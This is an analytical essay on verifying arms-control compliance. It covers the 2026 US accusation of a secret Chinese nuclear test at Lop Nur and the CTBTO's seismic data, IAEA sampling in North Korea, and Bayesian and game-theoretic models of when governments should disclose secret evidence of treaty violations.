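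There are good arguments against sharing the evidence earlier. NATO had 28 members in 2014, and a secret is more likely to leak when more people see it. Some governments might also have publicly rejected the evidence, exposing a split in the alliance, and Kühn and Péczeli saw the dispute as an ideal way for Russia to test NATO's cohesion. If the ECFR commentary is right, Berlin stayed silent even after its intelligence services had verified the charge, so information alone would not have been enough. Allied pressure might not have worked either, since Russia had kept Crimea despite European sanctions.

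Allied pressure failed in 2019, but that is weak evidence about whether it could have worked earlier. Trump had announced the withdrawal before NATO endorsed the finding, so Russia had good reason to doubt that scrapping the missile would keep the United States in the treaty. In 2015 or 2016 the Obama administration still wanted to stay, and a united alliance could have made a more believable offer to keep the treaty if Russia destroyed the missile. Russia would probably have refused, since it already knew what Washington knew and had chosen to deny it. But the downside of trying would have been small compared with losing the treaty.

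In 2014 Washington could have given a few capable allied intelligence services the missile's name and the test site and asked them to look for themselves, a middle course between briefing all 28 governments in detail and telling them almost nothing. That would have exposed less than sharing raw intelligence, and anything those services found would have been their own evidence. The public record does not show whether the Dutch confirmation began with an American tip of this kind.

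## What changes when an international body can check the claim?

No international organisation kept its own records of Russia's missile tests, so a government that doubted the American charge against the 9M729 had to ask Washington for more evidence or collect its own. The CTBTO, by contrast, monitors the world for nuclear explosions. When the United States accused China in February 2026 of having secretly tested a nuclear device, the CTBTO could check what its instruments had recorded on the day of the alleged test, although the recordings didn't settle the question. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could establish much more about North Korea in 1992 and 1993, because its inspectors had been inside the plant in question and wiped samples off the equipment.

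### The charge of 6 February 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It has 187 signatories, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including China and the United States, though both governments have separately promised not to test. The monitoring network is already running, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified. These detect vibrations in the ground and the sea, very low-pitched sounds in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

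The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. He said that China had muffled the explosions because it knew they broke its commitments, and that one of them had taken place on 22 June 2020. *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026) contains the official text, which he had circulated to the member states. He gave no evidence for any of these claims. Seismometers cannot detect preparations for a test or a state's reasons for muffling one, so at least two of the claims must rest on some other kind of intelligence.

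*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) points out that Washington had never before directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory. The August 2019 compliance report said only that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, and stopped short of finding a violation.

The CTBTO answered within hours. Its head, Robert Floyd, said that on 22 June 2020 the network "did not detect any event consistent with the characteristics" of a nuclear test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). He also said the network can detect tests of about 500 tonnes and above, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, so readers could see that a smaller test might have gone unnoticed.

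China used only the sentence that was more helpful to it. Li Song, its ambassador in Vienna, said on 11 February that the CTBTO's findings fully demonstrated that the charge was groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). The findings showed much less than that, because DiNanno had accused China of making the explosion look too small to notice.

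### A very small tremor

At the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, on 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details of the alleged Chinese test. A station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from China's test site at Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich time. Yeaw said he saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Six days later in Geneva he made a weaker claim, calling it "a probable explosion" (Associated Press, 2026, *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*).

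The station belongs to the CTBTO's network, so the organisation could check the time he had given. In a second statement the same day, Floyd (2026) said that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, and published approximate coordinates for both. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone. The second statement was compatible with the first, but readers of the first could easily have thought that the instruments had recorded nothing.

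Seismologists can often tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides and produces strong compressional waves, while an earthquake slides one block of rock past another and produces relatively strong shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the time of the alleged test, with strong compressional waves consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and some natural earthquakes look the same under those conditions. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American charge.

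Yeaw based his judgement on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, but the earlier nuclear tests at Lop Nur were much larger. The ten tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to RCTWG (2026), an earthquake and tsunami group in California. Since each unit of magnitude means ten times the ground motion, the smallest of them shook the ground about 140 times as hard as the 2020 event.

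In 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM.

Small events are also common in that part of the world, and the CTBTO's routine bulletin misses most of them. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Kitov (2026) searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, looking for faint signals with the same shape as recordings of known events. He found 30 events across a region several hundred kilometres wide, 12 of them on 22 June. The routine bulletin had listed only one, which was too strong to be the alleged test.

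Most of the 30 events occurred during the working day, and Kitov thinks mining and other industry caused the majority. Human analysts have not yet reviewed the list. It does not identify the event at 9:18, and most of the activity was in places already known for it, so the list does not explain a blast at Lop Nur. It does show that a small tremor somewhere in the region on a given day is not unusual.

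Even if the event was an explosion at the test site, the seismic waves cannot show whether it was nuclear. Yeaw estimated the yield at 10 tonnes for a nuclear device, or 5 tonnes for ordinary explosive, according to *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026). China could legally set off 5 tonnes of ordinary explosive at Lop Nur, where it was digging tunnels at the time. Yeaw answered that the signal came from a single shot, while miners usually fire a series of charges. This makes routine blasting less likely, but a weapons laboratory could still have set off a single chemical explosion as an experiment.

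If the explosion was nuclear, though, it was very probably a violation. The treaty does not define the smallest explosion it bans, and governments have argued about experiments that release almost no nuclear energy, but a ten-tonne explosion is far larger than any in that dispute.

### How a large test could look like a small one

A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and shakes the rock around it. If the bomb explodes in the middle of a large empty cavity, most of the energy heats and compresses the air instead, and the walls receive a much gentler push. With this technique, called decoupling, the explosion "looks much, much smaller than it really is," missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis told NPR (OPB, *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests*, 2026).

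To estimate the true yield, an analyst calculates the yield that would produce the signal without a cavity, then multiplies it by a decoupling factor. Yeaw's estimate of 10 tonnes assumed hard rock and no cavity. The formula seismologists use for the old Soviet site at Semipalatinsk gives about 5 tonnes for the same magnitude, although they fitted it to far larger explosions. Ben Dando of NORSAR told NPR that the event might correspond to tens of tonnes.

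The factor is even less certain. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report that gives 70, in a salt dome, as the highest factor on record, and an expected factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. Kitov reports factors of about 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-shaped cavities. The table applies these factors to Yeaw's figure and to 30 tonnes, as an example of Dando's "tens".

| Where the device explodes | Decoupling factor | True yield if the signal looks like 10 tonnes | True yield if it looks like 30 tonnes |
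|---|---|---|---|
| Packed into rock | 1 | 10 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 | 50 to 100 tonnes | 150 to 300 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 200 to 400 tonnes | 600 to 1,200 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 700 tonnes | 2,100 tonnes |

So the same tremor could come from an explosion of 10 tonnes or of more than a kilotonne. Much depends on the site's geology, which experts describe differently. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, say the site lies in a salt lake and so suits decoupling. Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock, which makes the last row of the table less likely.

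Decoupling also takes a lot of digging. Kitov estimates that hiding a 1-kilotonne explosion requires a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The volume rises in proportion to the yield, so an explosion of 200 to 400 tonnes would need a cavity of roughly 6,700 to 13,400 cubic metres. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite pictures of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. China could have dug the cavity earlier or somewhere else on the very large site, so the lack of change is weak evidence in its favour.

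Radioactive gas might provide a third kind of evidence. Kitov warns that it can seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock, so a test that seismometers miss may still be detected. DiNanno's speech cited no such evidence.

*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), by Philipp Rombach of the German institute SWP, makes the most confident outside argument for a nuclear test. Rombach reasons that if the explosion was decoupled, meaning set off in a cavity to muffle its seismic signal, the yield would be at least 200 to 400 tonnes, too much for a legal chemical experiment. But the argument is largely circular, because the high yield depends on assuming decoupling, and a laboratory conducting a legal experiment would have had little reason to hide it in a cavity.

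Rombach also interprets the second of the two signals as the collapse of the cavity. The CTBTO has not said so, and Yeaw spoke of a single explosion. A cavity muffles a blast well only if the blast does not break its walls, so an immediate collapse would be a little odd. The coordinates are also about 59 km apart, which does not support his reading. Locations for such faint events can be badly wrong, so the two signals might have come from the same place, but nobody can tell from the published figures.

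### What else does Washington have?

Christopher Ford, the official who publicly named the 9M729 in 2017 and later held DiNanno's job, finds the charge highly credible. He argues that Washington is plainly relying on more than seismic data, since it claimed to know about Chinese preparations. The 2020 compliance report had already raised concerns about explosive containment chambers, heavy digging at Lop Nur and interruptions in data from CTBTO stations in China, and it referred readers with security clearances to a classified annex.

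Unlike most of his readers, Ford knows what the annex said, so his confidence deserves some weight. But he is hardly neutral, since he helped write that report and has argued for years that the United States should carry out very small nuclear tests of its own. The annex also cannot contain evidence about 22 June 2020, because officials had finished drafting the report by then.

When NPR asked Yeaw whether the government had intelligence beyond the seismic readings, he declined to answer. A former senior official told CNN that information about the test had been declassified. If so, the government was free to publish more than a date, a time and a magnitude, unless only those details were declassified.

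It is also unclear why the charge took more than five years to make. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest an innocent reason. Between 2021 and 2023 the United States set off conventional explosions to learn how to recognise small, muffled tests, and the results may have helped analysts reinterpret old data.

China's foreign ministry called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume nuclear testing. In October 2025, President Trump had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that order just before he accused China. On the day Yeaw released the details, he also said the United States was ready to match the alleged tests (Tandon 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). In August he said suspected Chinese testing justified American preparations (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

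So the accusation was useful to Washington. But US officials had voiced the suspicion since 2019, well before Trump's order, so they are unlikely to have invented it all in 2026. They may still have treated doubtful evidence as firm because it suited them.

China has denied the accusation. *Nuclear Testing*, a briefing by Mukhatzhanova and Alvira for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, notes that China did not comment on the recorded events at all. It could have said, for example, that engineers had been blasting a tunnel that morning. Its silence counts slightly against it, but no nuclear power likes to discuss its test site, so Rombach goes too far in thinking that continued silence would be strong grounds for concluding that China did test. Yeaw says China refused to allow seismic stations as near to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its site in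 Nevada. If that is accurate, it also counts slightly against China.

PISM reported on 17 February that no other government had confirmed the charge. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expected the non-aligned states, a large group that avoids siding with the great powers, to refuse to criticise China on the basis of American claims. Yeaw conceded in Geneva that some countries might not fully trust American assessments, and said he believed more would be coming. Rombach advised Germany to take the charge seriously but to make its own assessment of the evidence. Germany can do this more easily than it could with the 9M729, because every signatory has access to the network's data.

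### The missing inspectors

In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, delivered in Geneva on 23 February, Floyd (2026) said that the treaty's negotiators never meant to rely on the network alone. To deal with disputed events too small for the network to identify, they added confidence-building measures, a consultation and clarification procedure, and on-site inspections. The inspections and the clarification procedure cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

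The treaty's clarification and inspection procedures would both have been useful. China would have had to reply to a request for clarification within 48 hours. If its answer was unsatisfactory, 30 of the 51 members of the executive council could have voted to send inspectors to look for a cavity, fresh cracks and radioactive gas.

Inspectors might even have settled whether the explosion was nuclear. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), a paper on very low-yield tests, proposes measuring the gamma rays from debris inside a test vessel and from the vessel's wall. These measurements, which would require access to the vessel, could indicate the yield and how far the chain reaction had gone.

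An inspection would still have been difficult. The treaty limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 km across, so a single inspection could not have covered both points the CTBTO published. Inspectors would also have had to arrive quickly, because argon-37, one of the gases they would look for, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days. After six years there would be none left to find, so the best evidence about June 2020 would be gone even if the treaty entered into force tomorrow.

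In November 2026 the CTBTO held another practice inspection. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, searched in Namibia for clues that organisers had planted. Floyd described the exercise in a Kommersant interview, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026), and repeated that real inspections cannot happen until the treaty enters into force.

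The two governments have begun to deal with the dispute outside the CTBTO. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported quiet talks about China's arsenal amid American doubts about its compliance (Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026)). On September 30 the United States set off a large chemical explosion underground. The official purpose was to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions, according to the Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects it directly to the kind of test China is accused of hiding. The results could help analysts reinterpret the 2020 recording, and would persuade more people if Washington published them.

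A week later, CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had been discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, and that China had raised the idea first (CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026)). The Shanghai news site Guancha adds that the two sides had also discussed test sites, that the talks were informal and preliminary, and that Reuters could not verify the story (观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026)). If the story is true, Beijing's position has shifted somewhat, since it turned down the Biden administration's invitation to Nevada. But a laboratory visit would reveal nothing about June 2020, and on a tour of Lop Nur, China would choose which tunnels to open.

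### North Korea's plutonium

The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but accepted inspections only in April 1992. In May it declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, taking about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site.

Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and sent the samples for analysis. Plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separating plutonium removes the americium, which then starts to build up again at a known rate:

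americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(*t* ÷ 14.3) − 1

where *t* is the number of years since separation. The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. A laboratory can easily distinguish these values, and the samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors. There was probably more of it somewhere, but the agency could not say whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

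Waste from the earlier separations would have settled that question, and American satellite photographs showed where it might be. Two undeclared sites near the plant looked like waste stores, and photographs from different dates suggested that North Korea had tried to hide them with earth and trees. North Korea said they were military sites unrelated to the nuclear programme.

On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, formally requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused. On 22 February the agency's 35-member board met in closed session and saw the American photographs. Three days later it called on North Korea, without a vote, to let the inspectors in. North Korea protested that the agency was using intelligence from a hostile country, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board declared it in non-compliance on 1 April,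 by 28 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions. In May the UN Security Council urged it to comply, by 13 votes to none. China abstained, having voted against the board's declaration in April.

The United States has had nothing like this support over Lop Nur. One reason is that the American photographs of Yongbyon only had to justify inspecting a particular place. They did not have to prove that North Korea had separated extra plutonium, because the agency's samples already showed that its declaration was wrong. A delegate who distrusted the CIA could still accept that opening the two sites would settle the question. The evidence that the declaration was wrong also came from North Korea itself, whose plant had produced the samples and whose officials had written the declaration.

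The request also gave North Korea a fair way to clear its name. An innocent government could have given up some secrecy and shown the inspectors two harmless military stores. Ryabkov had a similar chance with the missile's fuel tank, but no neutral body had formally asked him to open it. China has not received such a request about Lop Nur either.

The political timing also helped. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had uncovered a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq that the IAEA had missed while checking only what Iraq declared. The agency's members did not want to be fooled again. The Soviet Union, North Korea's old protector, no longer existed. The board might have been much more divided over the same samples and photographs in 1985.

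The agency depended on Washington more than the votes might suggest. American laboratories did some of the sample analysis, and the agency had no satellites of its own. Without American help it would have known that the declaration was false but not where to look next. An inspectorate that relies on other countries' satellites is likely to learn more about those countries' adversaries than about their friends. It can reduce the risk of being misled by treating a photograph as a tip and checking it on the ground, as Blix tried to do.

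The CTBTO's independence has a different weakness, because it owns its instruments but depends on governments to pay for them and host its stations. The American contribution for 2026 was still outstanding in August, according to SWP. A host state can also switch off a station, and China has allegedly interrupted data.

The IAEA, a neutral body, persuaded most of the world that North Korea was hiding something, but it could not make North Korea comply. Its inspectors never got into the two waste sites in 1993, and an American deal with Pyongyang the following year postponed the question. North Korea left the treaty for good in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

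The CTBTO has persuaded fewer people, but its figures have made both governments' claims easier to judge. China can no longer cite the CTBTO's network as proof that nothing happened, but a magnitude and a date are not enough for American officials to prove a nuclear test. On the public evidence, there was probably a small explosion near Lop Nur, but judging whether it was nuclear requires intelligence that only the US government has seen.

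## How far should an accusation on secret evidence be believed, and when does disclosure pay?

An outsider cannot see the intelligence behind the charge over Lop Nur, but can still estimate how likely a charge of that kind is to be true. The estimate depends on how likely the outsider thought a violation was before hearing the charge, how often the accuser would make such a charge if it were true, and how often it would make one if it were false. Bayes's rule, a basic result in probability, combines the three.

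### What an accusation is worth

Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that Washington investigates 1,000 suspicious activities and 100 of them are violations, so the prior probability of a violation is 10 per cent. It makes a formal accusation in 90 per cent of the cases that are violations and 10 per cent of those that are not. It therefore makes 90 true accusations and 90 false ones, and an outsider who hears an accusation should think it 50 per cent likely to be true.

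Only half of the accusations are correct, even though the accuser judges nine activities in ten correctly. Innocent activities outnumber violations by nine to one, so wrongly judging one in ten of them produces as many false accusations as there are correct ones.

The same sum is quicker in odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of an accusation if guilty ÷ chance of one if innocent)

The odds start at 1 to 9. The accusation multiplies them by 90 ÷ 10, or 9, which makes them even.

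Now suppose that the accuser wants to leave the treaty and would accuse 30 per cent of innocent states. It still accuses 90 violators, but also 270 innocent states, so belief in the charge should rise only to 25 per cent. An ulterior motive therefore weakens an accusation without making it worthless. The Obama administration wanted to keep the INF Treaty when it accused Russia in 2014, so the lower error rate suits that charge better. The charge against China came from a government whose president had already ordered nuclear tests, which suggests the higher rate.

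A second government's support can strengthen an accusation greatly or hardly at all, depending on whether that government has its own evidence. If it has equally good evidence of its own, its agreement multiplies the odds by 9 again. An ally that has only read the accuser's briefing will usually agree whether or not the charge is true. If it agrees in 90 per cent of the true cases and 80 per cent of the false ones, its agreement raises the odds by only about an eighth.

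| What the outsider learns | Belief before | Odds multiplied by | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accuser with no wish to leave the treaty makes the charge | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| An accuser that wants to leave makes the charge | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| A second state confirms it from its own evidence | 50% | 9 | 90% |
| A second state endorses it after reading the briefing | 50% | 1.1 | 53% |

The Dutch confirmation of the 9M729 charge belongs in the third row if the ministers meant that they had their own evidence, and otherwise in the fourth. Even separate evidence adds less if both governments can make the same mistake, as two agencies relying on the Nevada formula would have.

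Experts who have not seen the evidence add even less. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department assistant secretary for arms control, told a House subcommittee in July 2014 that he had no access to classified information about the missile tests (Rademaker 2014, *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*).

The starting figure of 10 per cent is debatable. Starting at 20 per cent would give a result of 69 per cent, which is close to the record of the 1984 charges (five right out of the seven that can be settled), though seven cases are too few to establish a rate.

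An accuser's past mistakes should raise the estimate of how often it accuses innocent states. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, writes that the yellow rain affair led many of America's friends and allies to conclude that Washington could not keep its evidence straight. He adds that some governments find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in penalties. An ally's doubts are therefore also weak evidence, unless the ally explains what is wrong with the case.

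### Why governments keep good evidence to themselves

In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan was lying to it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Officials recognised that publishing the evidence would help other countries stop Pakistan, but they withheld it. Carnegie and Carson offer an explanation for such decisions in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) and develop it in their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020).

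The argument starts from two quantities. The "incrimination benefit" is what a government gains politically when its evidence exposes a violator. The "adaptation cost" is the harm it suffers when others change their behaviour because of what the disclosure taught them, for instance by moving to a new telephone line or arresting an informant. A government faces a disclosure dilemma only if both are substantial. The adaptation cost is small if the violator already knows that a satellite is watching, or can't afford to move its factory underground. The incrimination benefit is small if the violator is a friend, because the government has no wish to expose it.

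Carnegie and Carson think that removing the sensitive details, which intelligence officials call scrubbing, usually fails because the details that reveal the source are often the ones that would let someone else test the claim. Other governments discount a conclusion presented without those details, since the accuser nearly always has a stake in the matter. Showing the details only to close allies can leave out governments whose support the accuser needs. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, but also need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

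Their solution is an international organisation that receives the intelligence and restricts it to a few vetted staff. The staff compare it with other information and, if they have the authority, send inspectors. The organisation then publishes its conclusions without the sensitive details. Governments have to trust it to keep the intelligence secret and to judge the evidence impartially.

To test this, Carnegie and Carson collected new data on the intelligence that states gave the IAEA and examined every case of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency began protecting intelligence better, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The book makes similar before-and-after comparisons for war crimes tribunals, trade disputes and foreign investment, and adds interviews with officials.

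The results support the theory, but this kind of comparison makes it hard to separate the effects of the reform from those of other changes at the time. Carnegie and Carson themselves credit the end of the Cold War with making the IAEA's reforms politically possible. The end of the Cold War could also have made governments more willing to share intelligence and some states less interested in the bomb.

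They acknowledge that their solution has other limits. Governments can still choose what to hand over, so countries with large intelligence services can quietly influence whom the organisation investigates. Information can also leak from secure storage. One official told them that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. After someone leaked a graph to the Associated Press, a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012) warned that careless handling of outside information would seriously damage the IAEA's credibility.

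The theory only partly explains the 9M729 dispute. It explains why Washington kept the designator and the test dates secret, since no neutral organisation existed to receive them. But Moscow probably already knew the two-launcher explanation, so the theory implies that the United States should have published it in 2014. Carnegie and Carson leave domestic politics and private bargaining out of their model, and factors like these, or bureaucratic habit, probably explain why Washington held it back.

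Their earlier paper, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), argues for another reason to stay silent. Publicising a violation can weaken a treaty, because other members learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by it. This reason applies most strongly to treaties with many members.

If governments often keep quiet about real violations, an outsider can infer little from their silence. In the first example, the accuser charged 90 per cent of violators, so an activity it did not challenge had only about a 1 per cent chance of being a violation. If the same government withholds half of all its accusations, those it makes are as credible as before. But the chance that an unchallenged activity is a violation rises to 6 per cent, not far below the outsider's initial estimate of 10 per cent.

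### Monitoring that exposes too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why an innocent state may refuse inspections that could clear it of an accusation. Inspectors who can see that a base contains no banned missiles can also see how to attack the base.

Their mathematical model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Leaving aside the discount that both apply to the future, the first state will keep its promise if

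[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from having the new weapon rather than being punished, and *k* is the cost of the effort. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the cheater loses its reward, either because the monitor catches it or because the finished weapon becomes obvious. If *λ* is 20 per cent and *τ* is 50 per cent, that chance is 60 per cent. Raising *τ* to 90 per cent increases the chance to 92 per cent.

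The inequality sets a minimum for *τ*. If satellites and spies are enough to reach it, the two states don't need inspectors. Otherwise the first state has to allow inspections, but its rival may also learn something useful for a war or an arms race from each extra one. Past a certain level of openness, the rival does better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum needed to deter cheating is above that level, no agreement is possible.

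The negotiations for the INF Treaty illustrate the trade-off. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and Moscow refused. American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors could have asked to see stealth technology and factory processes. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed access to only one missile plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it, and the two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

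The model leaves out the main difficulty in a dispute over secret evidence, which is deciding whether to believe the accuser. Its monitor sometimes misses a violation but never reports one that did not happen, and both sides see the result. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their conclusions, but that a higher rate would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state that complied might be punished anyway. The accusation over Soviet nuclear tests near the 150-kiloton limit was probably a false alarm of this kind.

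Their account of Iraq shows why an outsider should be careful about treating a refusal as evidence of guilt. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

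Suppose that 95 per cent of guilty governments and 60 per cent of innocent ones would refuse an intrusive inspection. An observer who thought a government 50 per cent likely to be guilty should then raise that estimate only to 61 per cent after a refusal. A refusal is stronger evidence of guilt when the request is narrow, such as measuring one missile's fuel tank, because an innocent state has less to lose by agreeing.

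### Detection without a response

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought governments paid too much attention to catching violators and too little to what would happen next. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, he argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains from cheating. He took the argument to a wider audience in *After Detection* (1961).

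He distinguished between restoring the military balance and punishing the violator. If the injured side only restores the balance, the violator can't lose. If cheating succeeds one time in ten and otherwise leaves the violator where it started, it is still worth a tenth of the prize on average. To deter cheating, the injured side has to add a penalty, which in this example need only be slightly more than a ninth of the prize.

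This assumes a response always follows detection. If other governments respond to only one detected violation in five, the cheater keeps the prize 82 per cent of the time and suffers the penalty the other 18 per cent. To deter cheating, the penalty would then have to be more than four and a half times the prize. Better satellites would hardly help, since the cheater already expects to be detected.

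Iklé expected responses to violations to be rare because, as Roberts recounts, he thought that world opinion had a short memory and that an injured government might not want to put its other policies at risk. He also thought that the evidence had to impress the public as "authoritative and impartial", which is difficult if most of it is secret. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, still makes a similar complaint, that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. That is hard to reconcile with Reagan's long list of charges in 1984.

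The Krasnoyarsk radar supports half of Iklé's argument. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) reports Russian accounts that Moscow expected the Americans to find the radar quickly but to treat it as a minor technical violation. So, as Iklé would have predicted, the near certainty of detection did not deter Moscow.

But he also thought political and economic penalties were unlikely to work without military ones. The Soviets nevertheless dismantled the radar without any military penalty aimed at it, and Koch and colleagues found no American response designed specifically for the radar. Washington also applied its diplomatic threat inconsistently. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements an essential prerequisite for new ones, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. The remaining influences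 on the Soviets were a demand that Washington never dropped, the delay to START, and a new Soviet leader who wanted better relations.

This outcome may be unusual. The study also covers Germany after the First World War, Iraq and North Korea, and of its four cases only the radar ended peacefully with the violator complying. Koch and colleagues chose known violations, though, so their cases can't show how often fear of a response stops a government from cheating.

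### Five ways to disclose part of the evidence

A government with secret evidence can choose among several kinds of partial disclosure, and can combine them.

| Form | What it reveals | To whom | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only | That the accuser believes a violation took place | Everyone | Nothing beyond the accuser's word |
| Private briefing of the accused | Enough detail to identify the activity | The accused government | To the accused, that the charge concerns a real activity; to outsiders, nothing |
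| Briefing of allies | Some of the evidence, perhaps in raw form | Selected governments | That the evidence exists and seems to support the charge |
| Checkable facts without their source | A place, a date or a measurement | Everyone | Whatever others can confirm with their own instruments |
| Transfer to a neutral body | Raw evidence or a tip | A few vetted officials | Whether the evidence survives expert scrutiny, and more if the body can inspect |

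An accuser who states only a conclusion gives up the least and persuades the fewest people. The Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Impasse* quotes Brian McKeon of the Pentagon as telling Congress that the evidence against Russia was "conclusive". Outsiders could see from this how confident he was, but they had no way to judge whether he was right. The secret version of a finding may also be no stronger than the public one. Koch and colleagues compared three of Reagan's classified findings on the ABM Treaty with the public versions and found them identical.

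Briefing the accused privately is the fairest way to begin if the accuser may be wrong. But it gives the information to the government most likely to use it against the source. It can't directly persuade anyone else, though a denial may hurt the accused later if the accuser publishes what it said in the briefing.

Briefings persuade allies most easily when the allies can partly check the claims. In the 1980s, American teams visited governments in NATO and East Asia, as well as China and Australia, to discuss Soviet violations. According to Koch and colleagues, the allies accepted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was an illegal early-warning radar but were unimpressed by the claim that the Soviet Union was preparing to defend its whole territory against missiles. The radar's position was easy to check, while the larger claim depended on a judgement about Soviet plans.

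Disclosing facts that others can check usually brings the most benefit for the secrecy lost, because those who had only read the accuser's evidence can then confirm it independently. An ally that hears about a test site and then finds the missile with its own satellite moves from the fourth row of the earlier table to the third. But the fact must also help establish that a violation occurred. When Washington published the time of the alleged Chinese test, seismologists could confirm a small tremor but not a nuclear explosion. Some facts also reveal their source.

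A neutral body can examine evidence that nobody would publish, and one did so with some success in the case of North Korea's undeclared waste sites. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, concludes that sharing intelligence creates risks for both the agencies that provide it and the organisations that receive it, but is critical to effective verification. Such a body has to exist before a dispute begins, because the accused state is unlikely to agree to create one afterwards.

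Whichever form a government chooses, disclosure pays if

(rise in the chance of an effective response) × (value of that response) > (chance of losing the source) × (value of what the source would still have reported)

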